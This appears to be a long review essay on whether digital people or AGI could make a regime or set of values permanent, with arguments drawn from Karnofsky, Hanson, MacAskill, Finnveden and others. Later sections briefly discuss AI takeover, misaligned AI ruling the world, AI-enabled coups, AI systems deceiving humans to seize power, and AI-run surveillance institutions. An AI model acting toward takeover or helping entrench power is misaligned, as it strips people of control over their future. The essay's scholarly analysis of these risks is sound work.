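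Suppose a frozen society and its neighbour have equal resources. The frozen society spends 10% of them on defence, and the neighbour spends 90% on an invasion but loses four-fifths of that in transport. The invaders arrive with 1.8 times the defenders' strength. If they need twice the defenders' strength to win, the frozen society survives. If three such neighbours attack together, they arrive with 5.4 times the defenders' strength and win. To stop them, the frozen society would need to spend more than 27% of its resources on defence. The society's founders could still choose its religion and its rulers, but its neighbours would largely determine how much it spent on arms.

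A comment on Overcoming Bias argues that a great deal of lock-in could be possible without an overwhelming advantage for defence if several moderate conditions held together: rivals preferred settling empty parts of space to attacking, there were few competing regimes and they shared some norms, and locking in certain features took fairly few resources. This is more plausible than expecting any one condition to be strong enough alone, but the empty space would run out. At a tenth of the speed of light, settlers could cross the galaxy, which is roughly 100,000 light-years wide, in about a million years. Long before that, societies near the centre of the settled region would have neighbours on every side.

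The expansion of the universe might eventually give societies a perfect defence by carrying groups of galaxies too far apart for anyone to travel between them. Assadi says this will take tens of billions of years, and Hanson's post gives roughly a hundred billion. Some societies might compete hard until then and pursue their real aims once they were safe. But those aims would have to stay intact through billions of years of competition, which Assadi expects to change them.

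None of Karnofsky's three replies shows that competition will end. But his argument needs only one of them to have a reasonable chance of succeeding, since Hanson's objection rules out deliberate lock-in only if all three fail. Defence in space seems the most promising over long periods because it doesn't require trusting an enemy or winning a race. However, it would help a new regime on Earth the least, because all its rivals are close by.

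### Would a future shaped by selection be locked in?

Suppose all three replies fail, and competition eventually fills the galaxy with digital people who work almost constantly and spend everything they earn on making more copies. This way of life continues even as governments change.

Competition could keep rulers and ideologies changing, which would not be lock-in by Karnofsky's definition, but it could also make one ideology permanent. In one of Assadi's scenarios, settlers who use resources only to reproduce and claim more space gradually outcompete those who also use them for other things. If every surviving society came to regard expansion as the purpose of life, that ideology would be dominant indefinitely, which would meet Karnofsky's definition even though no government enforced it.

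Ord's definition fits more easily, because almost nothing could change this way of life. Although a dictator who controls a frozen server could at least end his own regime, nobody in the competitive world could end the competition alone. Any group that chose to work less would shrink. This world would stop being locked in only if the competitors found a way to coordinate.

This future also meets Formation Research's definition of lock-in, since the pattern of work and reproduction stays constant over a very long time, even if governments and borders keep changing.

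Under Finnveden and colleagues' definition, whether an event locks in an outcome depends on what else could have happened. If an attempt this century to form a lasting world government had an even chance of success but failed, the failure may have locked in a competitive future. But if competition would have continued in nearly every plausible history, the outcome was already predictable and no event this century locked it in. In that case, Hanson's objection could be correct about where the world is heading while undermining the claim that people alive now can do much about it.

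Selection would also leave some features of a society free to change under any of these definitions. It acts strongly on how hard people work and how well they fight, but hardly at all on features that put them at no disadvantage, such as which language they speak or which of two equally demanding religions they follow. Garfinkel suggests that random drift matters more where selection is weak, so these features might keep changing for as long as people existed.

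## Would anyone choose lock-in, and does enough time make it inevitable?

Even if competition between societies ended, lock-in would still require somebody to want a permanent regime. Karnofsky expects somebody eventually will, partly because rulers have wanted one before and partly because the longer a society stays open, the more chances there are to lock it in.

### Who would want permanence

Finnveden and colleagues cite Akhenaten and the leaders of Nazi Germany, whose "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, as examples of rulers who seem to have wanted lasting control over the future but lacked the means.

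In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill adds a list of purges. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them between 1209 and 1229, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. In England, Mary I had Protestants burned at the stake, and a few years later Elizabeth I executed Catholics and outlawed the Mass. These cases are good evidence that powerful people often try to destroy rival beliefs, but weaker evidence that they would give up the ability to change their own minds. Finnveden and colleagues accept that perhaps almost nobody would build an institution whose goals they could never alter. But an immortal ruler who could change his regime at any time, and predictably never will, would be enough for lock-in under their definition.

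Immortality also gives selfish rulers a reason to care about the distant future. A mortal dictator who wants only power and comfort has no stake in what happens after his death. MacAskill points out that if the same dictator expected to live for a million years, self-interest alone would lead him to protect his position for that long.

Other people might choose lock-in out of fear. MacAskill imagines a democrat who thinks it reckless to leave a fascist takeover possible, and a fascist who feels the same about democracy. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson suspects many people think they know the best values, fear those values would lose out to competition, and so want central bodies to limit it.

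Some groups might want to make only one thing permanent. Libertarians might want a lasting rule against interfering with people's freedom. Many governments might agree to permanently ban a weapon that could destroy civilisation in a single use. Finnveden and colleagues point out that even people who have no idea what the future should look like might want to guarantee good conditions for later generations to decide.

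Finnveden and colleagues think biological humans would have a more immediate reason to choose lock-in, because a digital society running at 1,000 times their speed could go through many wars and revolutions in one human lifetime. If a 40-year-old lives another 50 years, such a society will go through 50,000 years of its own history in that time. For her to have a 90% chance of seeing no violent upheaval, the risk would have to be below about 1 in 475,000 for each year the digital people experience, which is far lower than any human state has achieved.

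She could therefore want extraordinary stability without caring about anything beyond her own lifetime. A society with that level of risk would still last only about 475 calendar years on average, far too short for lock-in. But Finnveden and colleagues suggest that people who had already set up central enforcement of treaties and continuous vetting of essential AI systems might be able to make society many times more stable with little extra effort. They admit that each further improvement might instead be harder than the last.

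Individuals could also make their own beliefs permanent. MacAskill thinks people may eventually be able to edit their own minds precisely, and that digital people could do so most easily. A religious zealot might make himself incapable of doubt, and a party member might prove her loyalty by making it irrevocable. Ordinary people might face social pressure to permanently reject some hated opinion. Such editing would require a much better understanding of simulated brains than copying them does. It would affect the long-run future mainly if the people who did it also held power for a very long time.

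A society might want permanent stability but be unwilling to pay for it. Finnveden and colleagues think stability might be cheap for a very rich society, which could afford both that and a luxurious life for everyone. They think getting different powers to agree is a much bigger obstacle than the expense.

### Lock-in without a founding decision

A government could become permanent gradually, without choosing permanence all at once. It could start with enough security to last a few decades and use that time to learn how to last a few centuries. Finnveden and colleagues note that this would let it spread out the cost, wait for better technology, and put off deciding which values to keep. If its members grew steadily more confident in their values over hundreds of years, they might become locked in without anyone being able to say when.

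MacAskill calls this kind of self-extending process "lock-in escape velocity". In his example, the leaders of a world government first make it very likely that they will hold power for 10 years. They use those years to secure the next 20, and those 20 to secure the next 40. If each period is twice as long as the last, 17 periods add up to more than a million years.

The leaders would need to become much better at holding power over time. With a 95% chance of surviving each period, they would have only about a 42% chance of surviving all 17. If their risk of losing power started at 5% and halved with every period, they would have about a 90% chance. Since each period is twice as long as the last, this would require the yearly risk to fall to a quarter of its previous level with each period.

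The early steps toward lock-in need not involve advanced technology. MacAskill and Assadi's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a dictator who starts with 10 years of secure rule, extends it by 20 years, and acquires the technology for permanent rule before that time runs out. MacAskill thinks the founders of the United States might turn out to have locked in some of their values, if the country goes on to dominate the world and builds those values into institutions that AI enforces.

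Control of resources could also lead to lock-in. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill warns that a country or company with a temporary technological lead could claim unowned resources in the solar system, including perhaps a billion times as much energy as the Earth receives in sunlight. It could then outgrow everyone else without fighting them.

Ordinary investment might be enough to cause lock-in. In *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* (2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano asks why the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago had so little predictable effect on the present. Someone who owns 1% of the world's capital today receives only about 0.3% of the world's output, because most income goes to workers. Governments may tax the fortune away, and the owner's heirs and managers will want different things. Christiano argues that if machines did all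 the work, someone who owned 1% of them could give them his own values, collect 1% of all labour income, and keep a 1% share indefinitely. Much the same would apply to a digital person who spent her savings on running copies of herself.

Patient owners would also increase their share of wealth over time. If a group with 1% of the world's wealth reinvested everything and grew by 3% a year, while everyone else grew by 2%, it would own more than 99% after 1,000 years. Christiano calls this result a "crystallization" of influence and considers it plausible but far from certain.

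Brian Tomasik's *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?* gives two reasons to doubt that shares of wealth would stay constant. Investors make different bets, such as Google or Pets.com, and political upheavals redistribute wealth, often by targeting whoever has most of it. Christiano accepted the point about luck and replied that his argument makes shares constant only on average. This is a large concession, because if luck kept moving wealth around until one owner had everything, someone who started with 1% would have a 1% chance of being that owner. The final result might be permanent even though the starting distribution didn't determine it.

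Hanson raised a related problem in a 2018 post on value drift, which Tomasik quotes. He allowed that designers might be able to protect an AI system's values from internal change by storing them separately and redundantly, but he still expected society's values to drift because some systems would gain influence and others would lose it. A society of digital people would drift in the same way, even if none of them ever changed their minds.

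### The argument from time

Karnofsky argues that over a long enough period, open societies "would simply gain ever more chances" to close, while even a few years under a government that wanted lock-in might make it permanent. Finnveden and colleagues similarly argue that if a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will almost certainly end up in one.

Let h be the chance that an open society locks itself in during any given year. If h never changes and locked societies never reopen, the chance that the society has closed after T years is

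P = 1 − (1 − h)^T.

If h is 0.1% per year, or a little under 10% per century, P is about 63% after 1,000 years and 99% after 5,000. A smaller h only delays the result. At one in a million per year, P reaches 99% after about 4.6 million years, which is still early in a future lasting billions of years.

No society has ever locked itself in, so nobody has measured h, and published estimates are personal judgements. MacAskill and Assadi think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. MacAskill also expects the variance in how good the long-run future could be to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. This is an estimate of how much will be settled, so it doesn't translate directly into a value for h.

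The argument that enough time makes lock-in inevitable supports Karnofsky's claim about this century only if something makes lock-in likely soon. Tomasik expects values to change so much before any lock-in that our descendants may differ from us as much as we differ from the mammals of 50 million years ago. If lock-in becomes likely only after thousands of years of such change, people alive now will have little influence over what it preserves.

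### Whose years count?

Karnofsky suggests that digital people could do this because they might fit a lot of history into the rest of the century. At 1,000 times human speed, they would live through 1,000 years in one calendar year. If h applied to every year they experienced, the chance of lock-in would reach 63% within 12 months and 99% within five years.

Whether h should be counted this way depends on what causes lock-in. Elections, plots and religious conversions can happen inside a virtual environment, so they would speed up along with the citizens, but building a chip factory or disarming a foreign army would not. If a tenth of the 0.1% risk comes from events that speed up, the chance of lock-in during the first calendar year would be about 10%.

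A permanent regime would probably need both kinds of event. If the necessary machinery took 20 calendar years to build, the citizens would live through 20,000 years of politics before it was ready. A faction that wanted permanence in their year 700 might be gone long before then.

Speed would also affect whatever might protect an open society or reopen a closed one. If it multiplied the chances of lock-in, protection and reopening equally, the outcome would come sooner, but lock-in would be no more likely in the end.

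### Changing the assumptions

MacAskill compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably but always settles in a slot. Tomasik compares it to a golf ball that rolls around until it drops into a hole, but he adds that the ball might never fall in, or that something might knock it out again. The table shows how much these two possibilities matter. Unless stated otherwise, h starts at 0.1% a year.

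| Assumption | Closed after 1,000 years | Closed after 5,000 years | Closed in the very long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| h stays constant and closed societies never reopen | 63% | 99% | 100% |
| h falls steadily, halving every century | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| h falls slowly, to half after 1,000 years and a tenth after 9,000 | 50% | 83% | 100% |
| There is a 50% chance that h has always been zero | 32% | 50% | 50% |
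| An open society may also become permanently protected, with a yearly chance of 0.2% | 32% | 33% | 33% |
| Closed societies reopen with a yearly chance of 0.1% | 43% | 50% | 50% |

A falling risk prevents lock-in only if it falls quickly enough. If h halves every century, nearly all the danger comes in the first few hundred years, and a society that gets through them will probably stay open. If h falls in proportion to 1/(1,000 + T), the society still closes eventually, even though it becomes safer every year. To have a chance of staying open indefinitely, a society, like MacAskill's dictator, must therefore reduce its yearly risk fast enough that the total over all future years is finite. Citizens might do this by learning from failed coups and by making their courts and elections harder to capture.

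Finnveden and colleagues answer that if many kinds of lock-in are fairly likely today and all of them later become permanently unlikely, society must already have stabilised in at least one respect. This is true under their definition, but it preserves the claim that lock-in is inevitable by making it much weaker. A society that had merely become very good at resisting dictators would count as having locked something in, even if its religion, laws and way of life kept changing for ever.

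The fourth row allows for uncertainty about whether lock-in is possible at all. Perhaps human societies will always split, argue and change too much for anyone to freeze them, in which case waiting makes no difference. Someone who initially thought this as likely as a constant lock-in risk of 0.1% a year should be more than 99% confident in it after seeing a society stay open for 5,000 years. A long period of openness would therefore be evidence against the argument that enough time makes lock-in inevitable, although the years before anyone had the necessary technology would not count.

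If protected openness is permanent and arrives at twice the rate of lock-in, a society still becomes locked in in one third of cases. To reduce this to 5%, protections would have to arrive at 19 times the rate of lock-in. This gives people who value openness a reason to hurry, unless hurrying leads them to choose bad protections.

In the last row, closed societies can reopen. If they reopen as often as open ones close, half are open in the long run. A closed period would then last 1,000 years on average, so these regimes would not be locked in as Finnveden and colleagues use the term. If closed societies instead had a one-in-a-million chance of reopening each year, they would last a million years on average, and only about one society in a thousand would be open at any time. The long-run outcome therefore depends almost entirely on whether a regime can be made that stable, and we can't establish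 that just by assuming enough time passes.

A closed regime is also less likely to survive the longer it has to last. Tomasik quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that an AI system with a small independent chance of going wrong each time it modified itself would be practically certain to fail over a billion modifications. Similarly, a dictatorship with even a one-in-a-million chance each year of being ended by, for example, a hardware failure or natural disaster would almost certainly fall within a billion years.

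The formula describes only one society. If 100 societies each faced the constant 0.1% risk independently, the chance that at least one was still open would be about 50% after 5,000 years, but less than 1% after 10,000. Having many societies would somewhat delay the point at which all of them were closed, provided that the closed ones did not interfere with the open ones.

### Are some things worth locking in?

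If an unprotected society is likely to become locked in eventually, people who want it to stay open to change may have to make some protections permanent. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that basic human rights might be worth fixing. They also consider an institution that can change only through a few approved processes, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Ord goes further in a footnote to *The Precipice*, proposing a principle of locking in the minimisation of lock-in.

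MacAskill (2025) writes in *Better Futures* that committing today to one vision of the ideal future would be "a great mistake", because people may still have much to learn about morality. He prefers to protect the way people make decisions, and would aim for a state from which society can steer itself towards the best outcomes, whatever they turn out to be. He calls this state viatopia. In viatopia, the risk of catastrophe would be very low, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions only after careful thought. In a February 2026 interview with Wiblin, he compared this to the US Constitutional Convention, which set up a process that left room for experiment.

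The comparison also shows how hard it is to lock in a process without locking in anything else. The convention's delegates had to reach a deal, and they protected some of their own interests from later majorities. Their Constitution prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and ruled out any amendment to lift that restriction sooner. It also gave every state an equal vote in the Senate, which no amendment can take away without that state's consent.

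MacAskill and Assadi would postpone permanent decisions where possible. They suggest that major treaties on digital rights and space should lapse unless governments renew them, and that a temporary ban could stop anyone from claiming resources beyond Earth too early. Renewal clauses let later generations correct mistakes, but they also put good rules at risk. A right that came up for renewal every 20 years, with a 95% chance of passing each time, would have about an 8% chance of surviving 1,000 years. To have a 95% chance of lasting that long, it would need about a 99.9% chance at each renewal.

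Permanent protections can also do more harm than the danger they remove. In one of MacAskill and Assadi's examples, terrorists with biological weapons pose a 1% risk of human extinction this century. A strong world government would eliminate the risk but permanently reduce diversity and freedom, making the future 5% less valuable. If an unharmed future is worth 100 and extinction is worth nothing, refusing the world government gives an expected value of 99, and accepting it gives 95. Accepting would be better only if the risk of extinction were above 5%.

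Even a well-chosen rule binds people who never agreed to it. Future citizens might have good reasons to change a list of rights, for instance because it failed to protect a kind of mind nobody had imagined when it was written. Defenders of permanent rules can reply that leaving everything open binds later people too, if it allows a dictator to take away all their choices. This is a strong argument for rules against seizing permanent power but a much weaker one for locking in the founders' other beliefs, and the founders would decide where to draw the line between the two.

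Elections might not keep a society open either. MacAskill mentions Max Planck's view that science usually advances because older scientists die and people with better ideas replace them. Moral progress may partly work the same way. If a virtual state were full and nobody died, the same citizens could hold free elections for a million years and keep electing much the same government. New citizens would also bring little change if the existing ones designed them to share their views. Founders who wanted the society to stay open would have to protect a supply of people who might disagree with them, and those people might vote to end the protection.

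## Does the argument need digital people, or would AI get there first?

Karnofsky does not think his conclusion depends on uploads. He writes that any technology would have similar consequences if it could copy minds and give someone extreme control over what people experience. He also thinks AI systems pursuing their own goals might end up running the world in place of digital people.

In his story, control of the virtual environment stops the citizens from changing anything, while copying supplies officials to enforce the ruler's wishes. A ruler with enough loyal AI officials might not need the virtual environment. His citizens could remain biological and live in ordinary cities, as long as all the soldiers, judges and tax inspectors were machines that would never change sides.

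### The argument restated for AI

Finnveden and colleagues gave the fullest version of this argument in *AGI and Lock-in*. They assume that someone has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. It does not have to be superintelligent, and they think AI that was well below human level in some areas might be enough. They make three claims about what people could then do:

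1. They could preserve very detailed descriptions of their values or goals far into the future without losing any information.
2. With enough investment, they could build institutions run by AGI that would very probably pursue those goals competently and faithfully, until something outside stopped them or the goals themselves required them to stop.
3. An institution of this kind could last at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if it could defend itself and had the backing of a large majority of the world's economic and military powers.

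The condition in the third claim excludes the competition that Hanson thinks would prevent lock-in. Under that condition, the institution has uncontested military and economic superiority from the start, which makes it what the paper calls a dominant institution.

Finnveden and colleagues think the arguments about storing information and fending off outsiders are solid, but are somewhat less sure that AI systems would keep carrying out their founders' intentions. They are most confident about a stagnant society on Earth and less confident about one that has to last a trillion years.

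These are judgements about what is feasible, and building such an institution could be feasible without being likely. Finnveden and colleagues accept that one could reasonably argue that humanity will die out, that evolution will favour whatever reproduces fastest, or that moral reflection will lead everyone to the same goal. In any of these cases, people might have been able to lock in many different values without ever doing so. However, they consider it unlikely that the future will stay deeply unpredictable for ever.

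Lock-in might also take less effort than their argument assumes. Finnveden and colleagues think the world's values might settle by default, without anyone founding a permanent institution, if people stopped dying, no major technologies were left to invent, and anyone could cheaply build AI systems that served any goal equally well.

### Machines in place of loyal copies

MacAskill's 2025 essay for Forethought describes how a dominant country might make a constitution permanent. The country would train an AGI to understand the constitution and want to enforce it, then build every military and police robot to obey the constitution and consult this AGI in disputes. It would also store copies of the original AGI in several places. As the working systems learned and changed, officials would reload the original to check them. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts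 of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton.

Finnveden and colleagues also ask whether a dominant institution could afford to have one AI system watch each person. In 2022, eight advanced graphics processors, which together probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain, cost about $10 an hour to rent. Watching eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the world's output, and there were only enough processors for a few million watchers. But the price of computing has historically fallen 6- to 300-fold each decade. After 20 years, the annual cost would be about $19 trillion at the slower rate and $8 billion at the faster one.

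They think much less surveillance would probably be enough. The institution would have to stop people from building extremely destructive weapons or a rival power, and from settling space beyond its reach. It could probably let them say what they liked, because no speech could persuade its army to mutiny. But an AI watcher might not understand what a more capable AI was doing, so the institution might also have to keep the best AI for itself or ban anything better.

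The AI version of Karnofsky's argument replaces two of its premises. It requires AGI, rather than digital people, to arrive in time, and AI systems that pursue their makers' goals, rather than copies who stay loyal. It still requires someone who wants permanence and controls the chips, factories and power stations, because an AI army that could not replace its processors would eventually stop working, as a digital society would.

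### Are designed minds easier to control?

Nobody has solved the alignment problem, which is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution would face an easier version. It could use AI of roughly human level, accept AI whose goals were close but not identical to its own, and spend years studying each system, because it could stop anyone else from deploying a faster or cheaper one. A faction still fighting for power would lack this last advantage, so it would have to use AI that could compete with its rivals' AI, even if it understood that AI poorly.

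Designers could also choose an AI system partly because its workings were easy to inspect, whereas an upload's maker has to accept whatever structure the person's brain has. Finnveden and colleagues suppose, for illustration, that a human-level AI could work out what 50,000 of a neural network's parameters do in 50 days. At that rate, one such AI would need about 2.7 million years to understand a network with a trillion parameters, but a million copies could finish in under three years.

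Human minds have an advantage here because people already know a lot about them. Testers could hold thousands of conversations with copies of the same person, under stress or the influence of simulated drugs, while software looked for signs of lying in the simulated brain. Finnveden and colleagues think this should give testers an excellent understanding of the person's goals. With an unfamiliar kind of mind, testers might not know which questions to ask.

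They still expect designed systems to give their makers more control over goals. People often need a reason to obey, and a monarchy may last longer if its subjects believe that God chose the king. An AI system could instead share the regime's goal. Developers who understood how training forms an AI system's goals could also try to leave out the human causes of value drift, which probably exist because they were useful to our ancestors.

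One cause of drift would be harder to remove. An AI system has to define its goals in terms of other concepts, and those concepts can change as it learns, much as judges can change the effect of a constitution by reinterpreting the word "person".

| | Emulated humans | Newly designed AI |
|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | Probably later, though Hanson has thought they might come first | Probably earlier |
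| Fidelity to human values | Start with one person's values in great detail, including the bad ones | Depends on training, and may only approximate what the makers wanted |
| Drift | Keep the human causes of change unless someone can edit them out | Might avoid some human causes, but learning could still shift goals |
| Self-interest | Each copy may want its own survival, happiness or power | Makers might be able to leave such aims out, but could also create them by accident |
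| Dependence on solving alignment | Not needed to give them human values, but someone still has to make them loyal | Essential if humans are to choose what becomes permanent |
| Moral status | Strong claim to the same status as other humans, so frequent tests and resets would probably be wrong | Uncertain, and some designs might come to no harm from being reset |

The row on alignment matters most for deciding whether AI makes the argument stronger. In the online discussion of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Greg Colbourn objected that the paper assumes people can control superintelligent AI, and put the chance of an AI takeover at about 90%. Fin Moorhouse, a co-author of the paper, replied that there are serious arguments on both sides. If Colbourn is right, few human rulers will get the chance to use AI to make their regimes permanent.

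An AI takeover could still produce lock-in, as Karnofsky suggests, but the 2022 paper does not establish this. Finnveden and colleagues expect that a failure to solve alignment would probably leave misaligned AI systems ruling the world. They explicitly decline to discuss whether stable institutions would be possible afterwards. Those AI systems might face a version of the alignment problem themselves, since if they wanted their goals to last, they would have to make sure that their successors shared them.

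### Which would come first?

Finnveden and colleagues say they expect AGI to arrive before brain emulation but give no reason. One reason to expect this is the slow progress in turning brain scans into working models. According to *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*, researchers tend to expect that the first AGI will not be an emulation, and Sandberg's median estimate is that the technology for emulation will first be available in 2064. In an August 2025 essay for Forethought, MacAskill cited forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus that gave a 77% chance of AGI by 2045. The two estimates come from different people and use different definitions, so the gap between them is only a rough guide.

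Hanson, in *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, took the opposite view, guessing that brain emulations were "a bit more likely" than AI based on large language models to reach human level first. He left graduate school in 1983 to work on AI because impressive demonstrations had convinced him that human-level machines were near, and he says similar demonstrations have appeared every decade since 1950. He prefers to look at the share of world income that goes to AI, which he said was very low and rising very slowly.

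Hanson was writing when the text generator GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were in the news, and AI systems can now do far more paid work than they could then. His reasons for thinking AI is far away also don't suggest that emulation is close. If his median estimate of about 2150 for human-level AI of any kind is right, emulation could come first and still be too late for Karnofsky's claim about this century.

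The two technologies could also affect each other's timing. Besides emulation and AI that programmers design, Eth (2017) describes a third route, neuromorphic AGI, in which researchers borrow key features of the brain's architecture without copying any particular brain. Work on uploads might therefore produce brain-inspired AI first. Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* reports a discussion in which Sandberg and the neuroscientist Randal Koene concluded that this need not happen. A team can copy a brain without understanding the brain's algorithms, so the team's results might not help AI researchers much.

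Even if emulation came first, it might not stay ahead of designed AI for long. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon said emulation was "not a stable resting point" but might help people build safe AI. Uploaded AI researchers could think far faster than biological ones, though their experiments would still need computing power. Designed AI could soon follow unless the uploads agreed to hold back. The first uploads might then matter mainly because they would decide what goals that AI had.

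If Karnofsky is right that emulation will need help from advanced AI, the owners of that AI will hold great power before anyone can make a digital person. They could decide who gets copied, who owns the servers and whether digital people have rights. A permanent regime might therefore be in place before anyone is copied.

### Would emulation be safer?

Some researchers have argued for trying to develop emulation early. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, concluded that it would probably be safer if it arrived sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. If one emulation needed a supercomputer, only a few could exist at first, and governments would have time to respond. But if an ordinary data centre could run a million, their number could grow enormously within days of the first success.

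This gives less reason for optimism now than it did in 2014. Research groups can already run simplified simulations approaching the scale of a human brain, but nobody can produce the data needed for a faithful one. The longer that data is missing, the more hardware will be available when the first emulation works. Also, Eckersley and Sandberg compared early emulation with late emulation, so their conclusion does not show that emulation is safer than designed AI.

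They thought the danger would also depend on computer security. Emulation would be comparatively safe if owners could generally protect their computing time, and open development would make it safer still. But if computing time were easy to steal, emulation could destabilise relations between countries, and openness might make things worse. Computer security would also determine whether a dictator running on a server could be sure of keeping control of that server.

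Minds that began as human may not be safer to hand power to than software that only imitates human values. Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, wrote that it would be reassuring if the first widely used emulations were mentally stable, humane and loyal to the existing order, but he treated this as something people would have to achieve. An early emulation with faulty brain chemistry might work well enough to earn money while lacking the original person's restraint or sympathy.

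Caplan, who expects biological humans to stay in charge of robot-like minds, thinks human-like minds are the more dangerous kind. In his reply to Hanson on Econlib (2016), he argued that human-like ems would probably do terrible things to the first generation of humans they met, because a small risk of conflict in each em generation would add up quickly. At 1,000 times human speed, a 30-year generation lasts 11 calendar days. If each generation had a 1% chance of starting a war with biological humans, the chance of war within five calendar years would be about 81%.

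Caplan's contrast depends on alignment, because a robot-like mind is safe only if its makers gave it the right goals. Uploads would at least start with human motives, which people have long experience managing through law, trade and punishment. That experience would help less with minds that copied themselves at will and lived through decades in a week.

### What emulation would still add

A loyal AI system could enforce a founder's rules, but it might not know what he would have wanted in cases they didn't cover. Finnveden and colleagues compare this to the Bible. Its authors have influenced the world far more than people who lived before writing, but nobody can ask them about moral questions that new technology raises. An emulated founder could answer such questions.

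An AI system might come close to matching the founder's judgment. It could discuss difficult cases with him for years, study everything he had said and done, and later predict his answers. This would probably be enough for someone who wanted to preserve democracy or ban a weapon. It would be less satisfactory if the rule was to do whatever he would have wanted, because nobody could check a prediction about a situation he never considered. The founder could perhaps have his brain preserved when he died and rely on AI to govern until somebody could emulate his brain, but this would work only if the preserved tissue still held what made him who he was.

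Emulation could also keep the ruler himself in power. Forethought's essay describes a scenario in which Stalin either uploads his mind or trains an AGI to imitate his personality closely, then fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Either method might preserve his policies. But if he wanted to go on living and enjoying power, an imitation would help only if he regarded it as himself. Medical advances might instead stop rulers from ageing, but a biological ruler could still die in an accident or be assassinated. An upload with backups in several places would be much harder to kill.

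Finally, uploads would be human successors with a strong claim to citizenship. Alice was a citizen before her operation, and she could argue that she still is one. A newly designed AI system could not make that argument, because it was never a citizen. People who want humans and their descendants to keep governing themselves therefore have a reason to want uploads, and a dictator would not share that reason.

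A dictator would find uploads a nuisance because they would have claims and independent opinions, and would bring their old loyalties with them. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences. A ruler could fill his society with citizens designed to support him, and would not need to watch them. A regime that could design its population might therefore prefer not to allow many uploads at all.

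### Digital people in recent writing on lock-in

By 2022, uploading had already become one of several possible routes to value lock-in. Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* quotes passages from *What We Owe the Future* in which MacAskill lists three ways people could extend their values far into the future: creating AGI agents with goals close to their own, specifying an AGI's goals directly, or uploading themselves.

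MacAskill's 2025 essay for Forethought starts with institutions run by AGI and treats uploading as one way for a ruler to escape death. It uses the term "digital people" when discussing self-modification. He also cites *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, which is about how a small group could use AI to seize power. In MacAskill's 2026 essay with Assadi, the dictator needs only some technology for permanent rule, and emulation is one candidate.

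The meaning of "digital people" has shifted too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists AI-enabled autocracies and digital beings who deserve moral consideration as separate challenges. In a passage on AI rights, it suggests that giving "digital people" more freedom could reduce their incentive to deceive humans and seize power. Here the term refers to AI systems, which can be made without scanning a brain. Karnofsky's definition was broad enough to include some such minds, but his main example was a copy of a particular human.

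MacAskill's *Better Futures* series likewise discusses how to prevent autocracy after AGI and which rights AI systems should have. In these works, digital people appear more often as beings who may need protection than as the officials and citizens of a permanent state. These writers have not rejected Karnofsky's scenario, but they expect that before a would-be dictator could upload anyone, he would have AI able to do most of the same work.
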